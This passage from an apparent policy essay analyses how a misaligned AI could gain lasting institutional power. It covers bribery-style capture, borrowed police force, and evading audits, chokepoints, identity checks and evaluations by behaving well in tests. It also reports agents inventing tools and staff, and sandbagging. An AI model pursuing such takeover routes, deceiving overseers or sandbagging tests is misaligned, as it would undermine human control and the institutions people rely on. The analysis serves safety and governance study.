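The short essay *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects instead that companies are not the most powerful human organisations, and that governments keep them in check. No major government would let a company keep nuclear weapons, though some companies might want them. Governments have a much worse record, including mass atrocities and several close calls with nuclear war, but none has ever ruled everyone or lasted for ever. The essay reaches no firm conclusion, but suggests that companies may be safe only because something stronger restrains them. At least one company became dangerous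 when its government let it keep an army.

### The East India Company

English merchants founded the East India Company in 1600, with a royal monopoly on trade with Asia. For most of its first 150 years it traded in India with the permission of local rulers. It had some forts and soldiers, but when it went to war with the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, it lost and had to pay a fine and ask for pardon.

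By the 1750s the empire was much weaker, and the Company was competing with a French company. Both trained Indian soldiers, and they backed opposing local princes. In 1757, at the Battle of Plassey, about 3,000 of the Company's troops under Robert Clive faced perhaps 50,000 led by the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal. Clive had made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, and some of Bengal's richest bankers supported the plot. Mir Jafar's men stood aside, the nawab fled, and the Company put Mir Jafar on the throne.

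The nawab of Bengal's government kept its titles and its court, but increasingly served the East India Company, which it was supposed to regulate. In 1765, after the Company won another military victory, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company used the taxes to pay for more soldiers, and by the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000, most of them Indian.

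The Company therefore needed force to take control, though it had needed little to become rich. Bribery and secret negotiation greatly reduced the force required, but Clive could not have offered Mir Jafar a throne without an army.

The Company also had advantages that an AI would lack. It recruited openly, and the Royal Navy helped it retake Calcutta a few months before Plassey. A misaligned AI would have no such ally unless it had already captured a state. The Company is also an unusual case, since the great majority of trading companies have never conquered territory.

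The company did eventually lose its power. Parliament brought it under closer control from 1773, and the British government took over its territories after a huge rebellion that began among its Indian soldiers in 1857. But the government did not return power to the people of Bengal, who remained under British rule until 1947.

### State capture in South Africa

A more recent case, which South Africans call "state capture", involved no army. It happened under Jacob Zuma, who was president from 2009 to 2018. The three Gupta brothers, businessmen who had moved from India in the 1990s, were friends of Zuma and went into business with his son. They gained influence over who became a minister or sat on the boards of state-owned companies, and those companies gave contracts to firms connected with the brothers. The cost of one order, for 1,064 locomotives, rose from about 39 billion rand to more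 than 54 billion.

The deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, said that in 2015 one of the brothers offered him the top job at the ministry and 600 million rand, then worth about $45 million, if he worked with them. He refused. The family also owned a newspaper and a television channel, and one of their companies hired a British public relations firm that stirred up racial anger to distract from the scandal. Meanwhile, the tax agency and the prosecution service lost many of their best investigators.

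All of this relied on appointments, contracts, money and publicity, which an AI could also use. Nobody had to threaten the ministries with soldiers, but state power still played a part. In 2016 prosecutors brought fraud charges against Pravin Gordhan, a finance minister who had resisted the Guptas, and dropped them within weeks.

Jonas described the offer in public. The Public Protector, an independent official who investigates misconduct in government, published a damning report on the scheme in 2016. The country's main banks closed the Guptas' business accounts that year, and in 2017 somebody leaked a large collection of the family's emails to journalists. Zuma's opponents within his own party won control of it and forced him to resign in February 2018.

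The reversal was partial. A judicial inquiry took four years to establish what had happened. By then the brothers had left the country, and in 2023 a court in the United Arab Emirates refused to extradite two of them. The state has recovered only part of the money, and the agencies the brothers weakened have taken years to rebuild.

South Africa is good evidence that a small group can capture much of a modern democracy without using force to get in. It is also good evidence that other institutions can resist, because the courts, the banks and much of the press stayed independent. But their success depended on people such as Jonas, who refused the Guptas, and whoever leaked the emails. AI systems loyal to the Guptas might not have refused or leaked anything if they had been doing those jobs.

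An AI might also be harder to catch than the Guptas were. They wanted money, so their scheme left inflated bills that an auditor could find. They also attracted attention, especially in 2013, when a plane carrying guests to a family wedding landed at an air force base. A patient AI could avoid both mistakes by charging fair prices on every contract and staying out of sight. However, the Guptas only had to keep one president friendly while they took the money. Lasting control would be much harder, because the AI would have to keep the courts, the banks and the ruling party from ever turning against it.

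### Whether rival AIs would check one another

Some of the institutions that stopped the Guptas might use AI systems of their own to look for signs that another AI was gaining too much power. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, and the outcome being much the same as before. Such monitoring could work well if the systems have different goals, because most of them would lose if one of them took power.

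Colluding to take power would be risky for AI systems. Suppose a takeover is worth 100, split equally among five systems, and failure is worth nothing. Each system could instead report the plan for a guaranteed reward of 10. Since its share of a successful takeover would be 20, it should join only if the plan has more than a 50 per cent chance of success. The systems would also have to trust one another to share the prize afterwards, even though each would have just shown that it was willing to betray people who relied on it.

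Five copies of one system might share a single goal. Each would then value the whole prize at 100, whichever copy received it, and should join if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. They would also have less reason to fear betrayal. So the number of AI systems matters less than whether their goals differ.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. That would help, unless the suppliers had all used the same AI to develop their products. Rival models can also cooperate, as they did when they fixed prices in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, although that is far easier than organising a takeover.

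Competition between AI systems may not protect people, even if the systems are real rivals. The English and French companies in India fought each other, and their rivalry was one reason both built up armies there. Competing AI systems could similarly keep one another from winning while all of them took work and influence from people. Rivalry is most likely to help if the systems answer to people who can still act on what the systems report.

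### Borrowed force

Every institutional route to power relies on force somewhere, but the state supplies it. A landlord can evict a tenant without owning a gun because a court can send officers to do it. Similarly, an AI that captured a government could use that government's police and army, as long as they obeyed.

An AI could hide its use of the police much more easily than it could hide an arsenal. It would not have to buy weapons or recruit fighters, and the officers would not need to know it existed. Police carry out evictions and arrests every day because the orders look lawful. An AI that had helped write the law could achieve a lot through such orders.

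An AI that took power through institutions would depend on people to enforce its decisions, and they could refuse. If a parliament voted to switch off a government's AI adviser, and the prime minister, who relied on it, declared the vote invalid, the head of the police would have to decide whom to obey. South Africa faced a less extreme choice in 2021, when its highest court sentenced former president Jacob Zuma to prison for defying the inquiry into state capture. The police were ready to arrest him, and he gave himself up. More than 300 people died in the riots that followed, but the sentence stood.

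An AI in this position might only need the police and the army to do nothing. At Plassey, Mir Jafar's men helped the East India Company by staying out of the battle. If the police and army commanders all asked the same AI what the others intended to do, and it told each of them to wait, the parliament might have no one to enforce its vote.

This need for human cooperation would matter less as states automated their police and armies. Kulveit et al. and Davidson et al. both treat that step as especially dangerous, because machines might obey orders that people would refuse. Until then, an AI could gain a great deal of influence without force, but to keep it against open opposition, the AI would need armed people to take its side or stay out of the way.

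## Whether chokepoint reasoning carries over from misuse to takeover

Police officers and soldiers who refused to cooperate could stop an institutional takeover at the very end. Safety planners would rather stop it much earlier, as they try to do with people who want to make weapons. Their reasoning about weapons has three premises:

1. Every version of the harmful plan passes through a few necessary steps.
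2. Somebody can watch those steps and recognise a harmful attempt.
3. Blocking those steps prevents the harm, because the attacker has no other way to succeed or gives up.

If all three are true, planners don't have to predict what an attacker will do. For example, inspectors who account for every kilogram of plutonium protect a city even from bomb designs that nobody has thought of yet.

Chokepoint reasoning can work without a rare material. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) applies it to hacking by dividing typical attacks into stages and looking for bottlenecks, the stages that give attackers the most trouble and defenders the best chance to interfere. Experts helped identify the bottlenecks by estimating the relative cost of each stage in past attacks.

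Chokepoint reasoning can also fail for misuse. A fraudster may need only a telephone and a plausible story, while a misaligned AI that wanted a pathogen would need the same laboratory supplies as a human terrorist. Whether the argument carries over therefore depends mostly on the method of harm, and less on whether a person or an AI uses it.

### Ordinary steps and an actor that adapts

All institutional takeovers would share some steps, such as getting people to act for the AI and keeping anyone from stopping it, but these steps are too broad for a government to block. A government could block something narrower, such as paying a lobbyist through a newly created company, but the AI could then use an old company or write to legislators directly. The narrower a step is, the easier it is to block, but the less likely a takeover is to depend on it. Building a nuclear weapon is different because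 it requires obtaining fissile material, a step that is both narrow and necessary.

The steps are also hard to recognise. One payment or lease looks much like another, so the combination of steps would be the clearest sign of a plan. But the bank sees the payments, the landlord sees the lease and a recruitment site sees the job advertisements, and privacy laws often prevent them from pooling this information. A government could build a system to monitor everything at once, but it would probably use AI to search the records, and a misaligned AI that captured the system would gain a very powerful tool.

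Blocking a step may also be less effective against an AI than against a person. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep misuse unlikely. The developer has testers try to get around the safeguards, measures how much effort this takes, and estimates how much the extra effort would deter real attackers. This makes sense for people, many of whom would give up if the work became frustrating. A misaligned AI would not get tired, and it might be able to run many copies of itself to work on the problem.

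Ngo and colleagues discuss a related problem, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. If a system strongly pursues a goal and a constraint rules out the best way to reach it, the system will exploit even small loopholes in the constraint. In their example, a system has learned to value both honesty and making money. If its idea of honesty differs slightly from people's, some of its schemes will be honest by its own standard but not by theirs. Laws have loopholes too, so a ban on AI-funded lobbying, for instance, might lead an AI to fund research institutes instead.

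Even so, an AI would sometimes have reason to give up. Each new attempt could expose it, and its developer might replace it with a newer model within a year. If blocking one route delays the AI by eighteen months, that may be enough to make it give up, even though other routes exist.

### Finding the smallest cut

Drawing the routes as a network shows how many points defenders would have to guard. Suppose that an AI wants a parliamentary committee to drop a proposed safety law, and that it has four routes:

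- Elmwood Freight, the haulage firm it controls, pays a lobbying firm to persuade the committee.
- Elmwood pays a think tank, whose reports appear in newspapers that the committee's members read.
- Sympathetic donors, whom the AI has persuaded, pay the same think tank.
- The AI operates a popular chatbot, which advises the members' staff.

A cut is a set of points whose removal breaks every route. Removing Elmwood breaks two of the four routes but leaves the routes through the donors and the chatbot. Removing the think tank and the chatbot as well breaks those two. No two points would be enough, so the smallest cut has three.

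A theorem that Karl Menger proved in 1927 offers a way to check this. The smallest cut has as many points as the largest set of routes that share no points except their start and end. In this example there are three such routes: one through Elmwood and the lobbying firm; one through the donors, the think tank and the newspapers; and one through the chatbot and the staff. If every plan requires the same material, the smallest cut is a single point. But each time the AI finds a route that shares nothing with the others, defenders have one more point to guard.

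Defenders can find the smallest cut only if they know the whole network, and they must also be willing to remove the points in that cut. Closing a think tank because an AI might have funded it would be a serious attack on free speech, even if the suspicion were correct.

Every route through the network starts with the AI and ends with the committee, but the calculation leaves out both. Abolishing the committee would defeat the purpose of protecting it, but people may be able to control the AI through the computers it runs on or the permissions its developer gives it. Those computers and permissions are more promising places to look for a chokepoint than anywhere in the middle of the network.

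### Many routes or many steps

A simple probability calculation can make a takeover look likely or unlikely, depending on how many routes to power the AI has. Suppose an AI has 20 independent routes and defenders have a 95 per cent chance of blocking each one. They have about a 36 per cent chance of blocking all 20 (0.95^20), which leaves a 64 per cent chance that at least one stays open. With only two routes, that chance would be about 10 per cent.

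Now suppose there is only one route, but it needs 50 steps, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing the AI. The AI's chance of staying hidden throughout is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. The defenders do badly in the first calculation because they have to succeed every time, but here the AI has to avoid exposure at every step.

A real plan could have many routes and many steps. With 20 routes of 50 steps each, the AI's chance of success depends on what defenders learn when they expose one route. If they learn nothing about the others, the AI has about an 80 per cent chance of keeping at least one route hidden to the end. But if exposing any route leads them to the AI, and they shut it down, each extra route only makes the AI more likely to be caught. It would then do best to try a single route, which has an 8 per cent chance of staying hidden. Investigators who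 trace an incident back to its source could therefore achieve much more than those who only close the account or dissolve the company involved.

The result also depends heavily on the chance of detection at each step. Five per cent seems high for something as ordinary as renting an office. At 1 per cent per step, the AI would get through all 50 steps unnoticed 61 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 per cent, 95 per cent of the time.

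Real steps are not independent either. Once a bank has accepted Elmwood as a customer, the next hundred payments may add little risk. But a journalist who notices one odd payment may go back and examine all of them.

Research on cyberattacks also suggests caution about multiplying the chances of success at each step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses this method to estimate how likely an AI is to complete a long attack and gets 8.4 per cent, whereas test results for an AI at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suggest 60 per cent. The paper does not explain the gap. One possible reason is that an AI capable enough to complete the early stages is probably good at the later ones too, and another is that it can retry failed steps. For the same reasons, multiplying the chances of 50 separate steps could underestimate the likelihood of an institutional takeover.

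According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), some researchers argue that traditional probability methods can't be applied to loss of control in complex systems that include AI. Those methods add up the failures of separate parts, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that harm can come from how parts interact even when each works as designed. For example, a bank, a regulator and a newspaper might each do its job properly while nobody notices what Elmwood is doing.

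Exposure also helps only if somebody acts on it. British branch managers complained for years that the Horizon accounting system was wrong before a court agreed with them. If people acted on only one exposure in ten, each step would have a 0.5 per cent chance of stopping the plan, and the AI would complete all 50 steps 78 per cent of the time.

### Whether anyone can list the routes

To use either calculation, defenders would need to know roughly how many routes there are. They can list the broad categories, since money, hired labour, companies, persuasion and political influence cover most of what an AI could do inside institutions, but there are too many specific plans to list. A plan with ten stages, each of which the AI can carry out in four ways, has more than a million versions.

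Documents that classify the dangers of AI often miss even broad categories. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 such documents and sorted them into 24 groups. The average document covered 8 of the groups, and the most thorough covered 20. Only 7 per cent of the documents included risks from interactions between AI systems, which would matter in a takeover involving several systems. Slattery and colleagues also expect new kinds of risk to emerge as AI systems become more autonomous.

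Even a small system can fail in many specific ways. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an attempt to work out how the controls on one fairly simple system could fail. Using a language model, the researchers produced about 250 scenarios, found them far too detailed to be useful, and grouped them into about 30 types. In one type, the person in charge stops checking a system because it has performed well so far, which is more or less what happened to Ruth at Elmwood.

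A list of types can still help defenders. For example, a rule that companies must be able to explain their major decisions without using their software would obstruct many plans that nobody has described. But a list can't show that defenders have covered every route.

### Judging a risk without a specific path

Ngo and colleagues consider it an unacceptable risk to deploy power-seeking AI systems with human-level or greater abilities, even if nobody can identify a specific way the systems would gain power. They argue that highly intelligent agents should be very effective at achieving their goals, and that a misaligned AI would have a motive to disempower people who might otherwise switch it off. Similarly, a beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can expect to lose without being able to predict the winning moves.

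This claim seems hard to test, because even if defenders closed every path that anybody had described, its supporters could reply that the AI would find another one. The chess comparison also assumes that winning is possible, as it is against a beginner at chess, but lasting control over humanity may be out of reach for any agent, however intelligent.

Researchers can at least test whether AI systems have the properties that the argument relies on. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviews 19 studies of eight such properties, including strategic deception, persuasion and self-preservation. It rates loss of control as "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Many of the studies found worrying behaviour, but none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the experiment.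 The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it may understate what newer ones can do, but it also selected studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

Better evidence may be impossible to get for the most dangerous properties, because a realistic experiment could itself be dangerous. The review also warns that a risk with complicated causes will tend to look less well supported than an equally serious one with simple causes. Regulators should take this into account, but only as a reason not to dismiss the risk, rather than as evidence that a takeover would succeed.

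Sienicki and Sienicki think that anyone who proposes a pathway to disempowerment should explain why the available ways of correcting the problem would fail. This takes more than a general argument, but they don't require a detailed plot. They also don't count evidence for one stage of the pathway as evidence for the next.

Elmwood shows how such an explanation might go. Ruth could dismiss the AI, but the loan she signed makes this very expensive. Regulators could investigate, but the firm has broken no law, and customers could leave, but the service is good. This reasonably explains how an AI might keep control of one haulage firm, and it doesn't require predicting each of the AI's decisions. Explaining disempowerment would require similar explanations for parliament, the courts, the press and the police, and those are much harder to find.

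The two positions conflict less than they first appear to, because they suit different decisions. Ngo and colleagues discuss deploying systems that seek power. A developer who knew that a system sought power would need no further reason to hold it back. But a government considering whether to shut down a useful system that showed no sign of seeking power could reasonably ask for the kind of explanation that Sienicki and Sienicki want.

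### Computing hardware

Every AI needs computer chips to run on, whatever its plan. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says chips appeal to regulators because authorities can detect them, deny access to them and count them, which is much harder to do with training data or an AI's abilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) identifies chokepoints in chip manufacturing, distribution and user access.

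*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could use computing hardware to restrain AI, and how they could lose that ability. A few factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Governments could require owners to keep large groups of chips in monitored sites, ban training runs above a certain size, and inspect one another's sites to verify compliance. Major powers might resist such inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

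Chips meet four of the five conditions for a physical chokepoint, because they are necessary, scarce, visible and available from few suppliers. They fail the fifth because they have a huge number of innocent uses. These uses matter less for controlling the training of the largest models, since few organisations do that and a regulator could question each of them.

Controls on hardware would work best before a dangerous model exists, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. The largest openly available models are about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Training also creates many copies of a model on different machines, and Barnett points out that nobody has found a way to prove to other countries that every copy is gone. Barnett rates creating a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

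Limits on training would also weaken over time, as developers learn to do more with less computing power. By the estimates Barnett cites, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Assuming the same chips and training time, a training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need 100 after about six years at the slower rate, or after less than two at the faster one. Researchers are also getting better at dividing a training run among many small sites, which inspectors would find harder to track.

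If a dangerous AI had already escaped, the difficulty of shutting it down would depend on where it was running. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) expect shutdown to be relatively simple if the AI is only in data centres, but they are not sure that anyone could shut it down if it has spread to large numbers of personal computers. They suggest studying last resorts such as turning off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area.

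An AI that works through institutions might never need to escape. Suppose it runs in a registered data centre, paid for by its owner, and advises companies and ministers. Inspectors would know where it was and how many chips it used. They might be able to detect that the chips were training a new model or doing forbidden work, such as designing a biological weapon. But they could not tell from the chips whether its advice on a tax law was slanted. Control over hardware lets people stop an AI they already distrust, but is much less useful for finding out whether they should distrust it.

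The controls also need governments to create and enforce them, as nuclear inspections do, and some of the technology is not ready. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis judge that authorities could already track chip shipments, but that chips able to report their own location securely still need a lot of work. A bigger problem is that an AI with political influence, unlike uranium, could help to keep the rules weak.

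### Identity checks and payments

An AI that had escaped from its developer would want to rent computers, open accounts and hire people. To make this harder, Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud computing providers, online financial services and freelance job sites strictly check customers' identities or require proof that they are human. They also suggest publicity campaigns urging people not to cooperate with rogue AIs.

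These measures would work best against an AI with no human allies. They stop working once a real person helps it, whether for money, out of loyalty or, like Ruth, unknowingly. A publicity campaign would not deter Ruth, because she doesn't think she is helping a rogue AI.

Stopping payments would disrupt more of the network than closing any one company. In the committee example, it would break the three routes that involve a lobbying firm or a think tank, but not the one in which a chatbot advises the staff. It would also be hard to do without stopping honest donations, and anyone whose wages depended on the AI's companies would probably object.

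Identity and payment checks can be useful even when they don't block a route, because they force the AI to involve more people. If they added ten steps to the 50-step plan, each with the same 5 per cent risk of exposure, the AI's chance of staying hidden would fall from about 8 per cent to 5 per cent.

### The developer's control of the model

The developer may be able to block more routes at once than anybody else, because it can limit what an AI does before the AI deals with the outside world. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, recommend this approach because researchers still know too little about what AI systems can do and are inclined to do. They would limit three things that people can control directly:

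- the deployment context, which is the job the system does and the setting in which it does it
- its affordances, which are the tools and resources it can use to affect the world
- its permissions, which are the actions it may take with them

If Elmwood's AI had only the maps and addresses it needs to plan routes, it couldn't contact a lobbying firm or pay a think tank by itself, and nobody would have to anticipate those plans to prevent them. Of all the candidates, limiting the AI's access in this way comes closest to a single point that every path to power must pass through.

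The developer's control weakens as people find the AI more useful. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI systems into more important work with wider access. They also warn that an advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more tools and permissions. Ruth might grant these just because the AI told her, truthfully, that it could save her time.

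Some routes need almost no permissions, since an AI that can only answer questions can still give a minister slanted advice. Developers also lose control of models that other people can copy, because whoever has a model's weights decides what it may do. The developer's own staff may come to trust the AI too much, particularly if it helps write the software that monitors it.

Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction triggered it. People would then have to keep preventing such triggers for as long as the vulnerability lasted.

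Several safeguards should be safer than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. If four safeguards each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, all four would fail once in 10,000 times. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that safeguards that look separate may depend on the same infrastructure, institutions or sources of information. If the same AI model checked identities, screened payments, monitored data centres and reviewed the developer's records, all four could fail together one time in ten.

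### When people don't want to use the controls

All these controls depend on people willing to use them. Sienicki and Sienicki divide an intervention into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. An AI working through institutions could hinder each stage. Its lawful purchases would be hard to detect, its slanted advice would be hard to understand, and officials who relied on it would be slow to decide. By the time they switched it off, the damage might be hard to undo, since shutting down Elmwood's AI would not cancel Ruth's loan or repeal a law the AI had helped write.

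People could shorten this process by agreeing on some responses in advance. For example, a company could set its AI to stop automatically if it tried to open a new bank account, without waiting for anyone to work out why. This would not help with slanted advice, which has no such obvious warning sign.

Dependence is harder to deal with because people may have good reasons to defend the AI. Barnett expects that advanced systems could do dangerous jobs, contribute to medical breakthroughs and become people's companions. A government that wanted to switch off such a system would have to explain to patients and employees why a danger they couldn't see justified a loss they would notice immediately. Barnett considers this kind of dependence difficult but not impossible to reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest keeping independent backup systems and people who still know how to do the work, so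 that switching the AI off is less disruptive.

The controls are therefore easiest to use early, when few people depend on AI, but that is also when there is least evidence that they are needed. Barnett doubts that governments should wait for clearer evidence, because nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return and governments might discover it only after passing it. Barnett recommends starting with measures that cost relatively little and don't stop any AI from running, such as recording where the chips are and keeping their production concentrated. A later government could then still restrain AI if enough people wanted it to.

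## Why sandboxed tests struggle to measure institutional influence

Governments could more easily act early if developers could measure, before releasing a model, how much influence it could gain over institutions. Developers already test models for other dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's plan for handling severe risks, describes tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Experts in the field wrote the tests, which cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent.

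Sandboxed tests work best when the task is bounded, success is clear and the result comes quickly. In a typical hacking test, a model has to steal a hidden file from a small network that the tester has built. The model can't go outside the network, it either gets the file or doesn't, and the test is over by the next morning. The tester can then wipe the computers and repeat the test another hundred times.

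A test of whether a model could gain lasting influence over a city's planning office has no clear boundary, because the model could work through the planners, the council, local builders or the newspapers. Success is also hard to identify, since planners who follow the model's advice may be doing so only because the advice is good. And testers would have to wait years to see whether the influence lasts.

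### What a sandbox leaves out

A model has influence only if people respond to it, so a test needs either real people or a good imitation of them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) compared a model's conversations with real and simulated people. The model used manipulative tactics more often with the simulated people, probably because simulated people behaved differently in conversation. If simulated people change even what the model does, they are unlikely to be a good guide to how a planner would react.

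People also come to depend on an adviser over months or years, and a tester can't measure this by scaling up the result of a short experiment. In the experiments on political opinions, one open conversation had a far larger effect than eight weeks of covert argument. A simulation can run through a year of business in a few hours, but it can't speed up the loss of a human planner's skills. By the time a two-year trial ended, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

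Even with real people and plenty of time, researchers would have to agree on what to measure. They might measure how much money an AI controls, how many decisions it changes, or how hard it is to remove, and these measures can rank the same AIs in opposite orders. Suppose one AI has $1 million in an account that a court could freeze tomorrow, and another has no money but gives advice that a minister can't do without. The first ranks higher on money, but the second is harder to remove and probably more powerful. Counting changed decisions is also difficult, because the tester has to know what people would have decided without the AI.

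A realistic trial could also do real harm. A tester can let a model attack a copy of a company's network without hurting anyone, but can't make a copy of a city council. If the model succeeds in a realistic trial, a real council makes a worse decision. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment on people, so they looked for small changes in belief and behaviour as a sign of what might happen when more is at stake.

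The result would depend on the society as well as the model. Even within Britain, the AI's lead over human persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points across ten policy issues. A tester would need many institutions to average out such differences between them. If an AI raised the share of committees that approve a bad plan from 20 to 30 per cent, an experiment with the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting this would need about 290 committees with the AI and another 290 without it. Few countries have that many similar committees, and real committees talk to one another. The result could also be out of date within a year if the law changed or rivals acquired better AI.

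A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for results that differ greatly from how a model would perform in real conditions. Its remedy is to test in a way that overcomes the problem, or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Experts could at least debate where to set that limit for hacking, but there is no obvious limit for institutional influence.

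Running more trials helps only to a limited extent. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about 1 per cent of the time, but only in situations that the model treats like the trials. A model seeking lasting influence would have good reason to behave well in all 300 trials, so the estimate may not hold once it is deployed.

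### Games and simulated firms

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, an early attempt to measure power-seeking. The benchmark uses text adventure games, in which the player reads a scene and chooses an action from a menu. Labels show how each choice affects the player's power and whether it breaks an ethical rule.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) gives the formula for power, which adds up an agent's gains in physical power, money, wellbeing and influence during each game, then averages the totals over several games. The benchmark also recognises thirteen kinds of ethical violation.

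*AI Deception* (2023) recounts that agents that learned by trial and error, without any ethical restraint, were best at reaching their goals and behaved unethically most often. Language models such as GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between behaving ethically and succeeding. These findings were useful early evidence that rewarding an agent only for results can teach it to deceive.

A result from the game is much weaker evidence about how far an agent would get in a real institution. The game's author has decided which lies work, so an agent can't discover a route the author didn't write, and characters can't respond in ways the author didn't foresee. Adding up the four kinds of power also assumes that a unit of money is worth the same as a unit of influence. For Elmwood Freight's AI, Ruth's signature might be more useful than all the money in the firm's bank account.

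Akbulut and colleagues object more generally to benchmarks of this kind. Manipulation succeeds only if somebody changes their mind, so a benchmark without human participants can record attempts but can't show whether they would have worked.

Simulated firms improve on the games in some ways. The agent can write whatever it likes to a supplier, has to keep a plan going for a simulated year, and gets a score in dollars. But the models that made thousands of dollars with simulated vending machines lost money when they started real businesses. The bank balance also measures wealth, not control. A tester could learn more about control by having a simulated owner try to dismiss the agent halfway through and recording what the agent had done to make that difficult. However, the simulated owner still wouldn't have Ruth's worries about a $10 million loan.

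### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Controlled persuasion trials use real participants. In one such study, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

As in the earlier persuasion experiments, participants gave their opinions twice, for example on how to divide an investment between a safe fund and a risky one. In between, some talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them one way. In one version, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In another, it had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive people or invent information. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI. Afterwards, everyone could act on their final opinion by signing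 a petition, asking to see an adviser, or giving up or risking some of their bonus payment.

In the public policy experiments, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent when they gave it only the goal. Another language model classified the replies, after the researchers had checked its judgement against people's. Yet on most measures, participants were no more likely to change their views or behaviour when the researchers told the model to manipulate them.

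Some tactics may have backfired. Participants were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged other people or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting.

The results also varied widely by subject. Compared with reading the cards, talking to the AI made people more likely to change their minds about an investment and to stake money on it. On public policy, it changed opinions and made people more willing to sign a petition, but not significantly more willing to donate. On health, it had no significant effect on what people did. This may be partly because the health cards, which participants believed were focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive.

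Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a developer should test a model in the places and on the subjects where people will use it. A general-purpose chatbot could therefore need testing almost everywhere and on almost every subject.

The study by Akbulut and colleagues improves on most earlier ones by measuring behaviour as well as opinion and by covering a country outside the West. But the funds, food supplements and non-profit groups were all invented, and participants in the policy experiments could not leave the browser window to check whether the groups existed, whereas an official could look them up or ask a colleague. The study also counts anyone who changed their mind as a success, whether the model manipulated them or gave them a good reason. Akbulut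 and colleagues acknowledge that studying one person at a time reveals little about groups or whole societies.

### Supervised real deployments

Researchers can also give an AI a real job and observe it. The AI then deals with real suppliers, customers and money, and the work can continue for months, as it has at Andon Market in San Francisco.

The AI Village, a project of the non-profit group Sage, gives several agents their own computers, internet access and a shared chat room, and lets the public watch them pursue goals together. In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity in their first month. They later organised an event in a San Francisco park, which about two dozen people attended. Agents could therefore already get strangers to donate money and attend an event. But many of those people probably came because they were curious about AI, and an AI that had to conceal what it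 was could not rely on that curiosity.

Watching the agents closely enough is hard. Andon Labs could read nearly every customer conversation at its seven office vending machines, but not all the agents' reasoning and internal messages. It used other AI systems to look for misbehaviour as it happened, but to save money it showed them only a short stretch of messages at a time, so they often couldn't tell whether an agent was telling the truth. Andon therefore also had a reasoning model search much longer records afterwards. It also gave the agents notebooks, which it read despite telling them that nobody else could.

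Even with all this information, the agents' behaviour was hard to interpret. One claimed to have a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart, and when an employee questioned it, invented technical details of how the tool worked. Another made up four members of a pricing team. Andon thinks almost all such lies were attempts to please customers, and says deception can be hard to distinguish from forgetting or error. An agent acting as chief executive wrote about its "empire", but never acted on the idea. Another created a board of directors and made a trusted customer its chairman. It seems to have been role-playing a business, though in a misaligned system the same act might be the first step towards capturing a company.

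Supervision also changes the result. Andon's staff stopped one agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license its algorithms, so nobody found out how the university would have replied. With a more dangerous plan, a responsible supervisor has to step in before the AI gains lasting influence, so the trial can never show whether the plan would have succeeded.

### How safety frameworks treat persuasion and manipulation

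When OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, persuasion was one of four categories of danger that it tracked. OpenAI removed it in April 2025. It now tracks a capability only if the danger meets five conditions:

1. There is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
2. Tests can measure it.
3. The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
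4. The harm was not already possible with the tools of 2021.
5. People would feel the harm immediately, or would have no feasible way to put it right.

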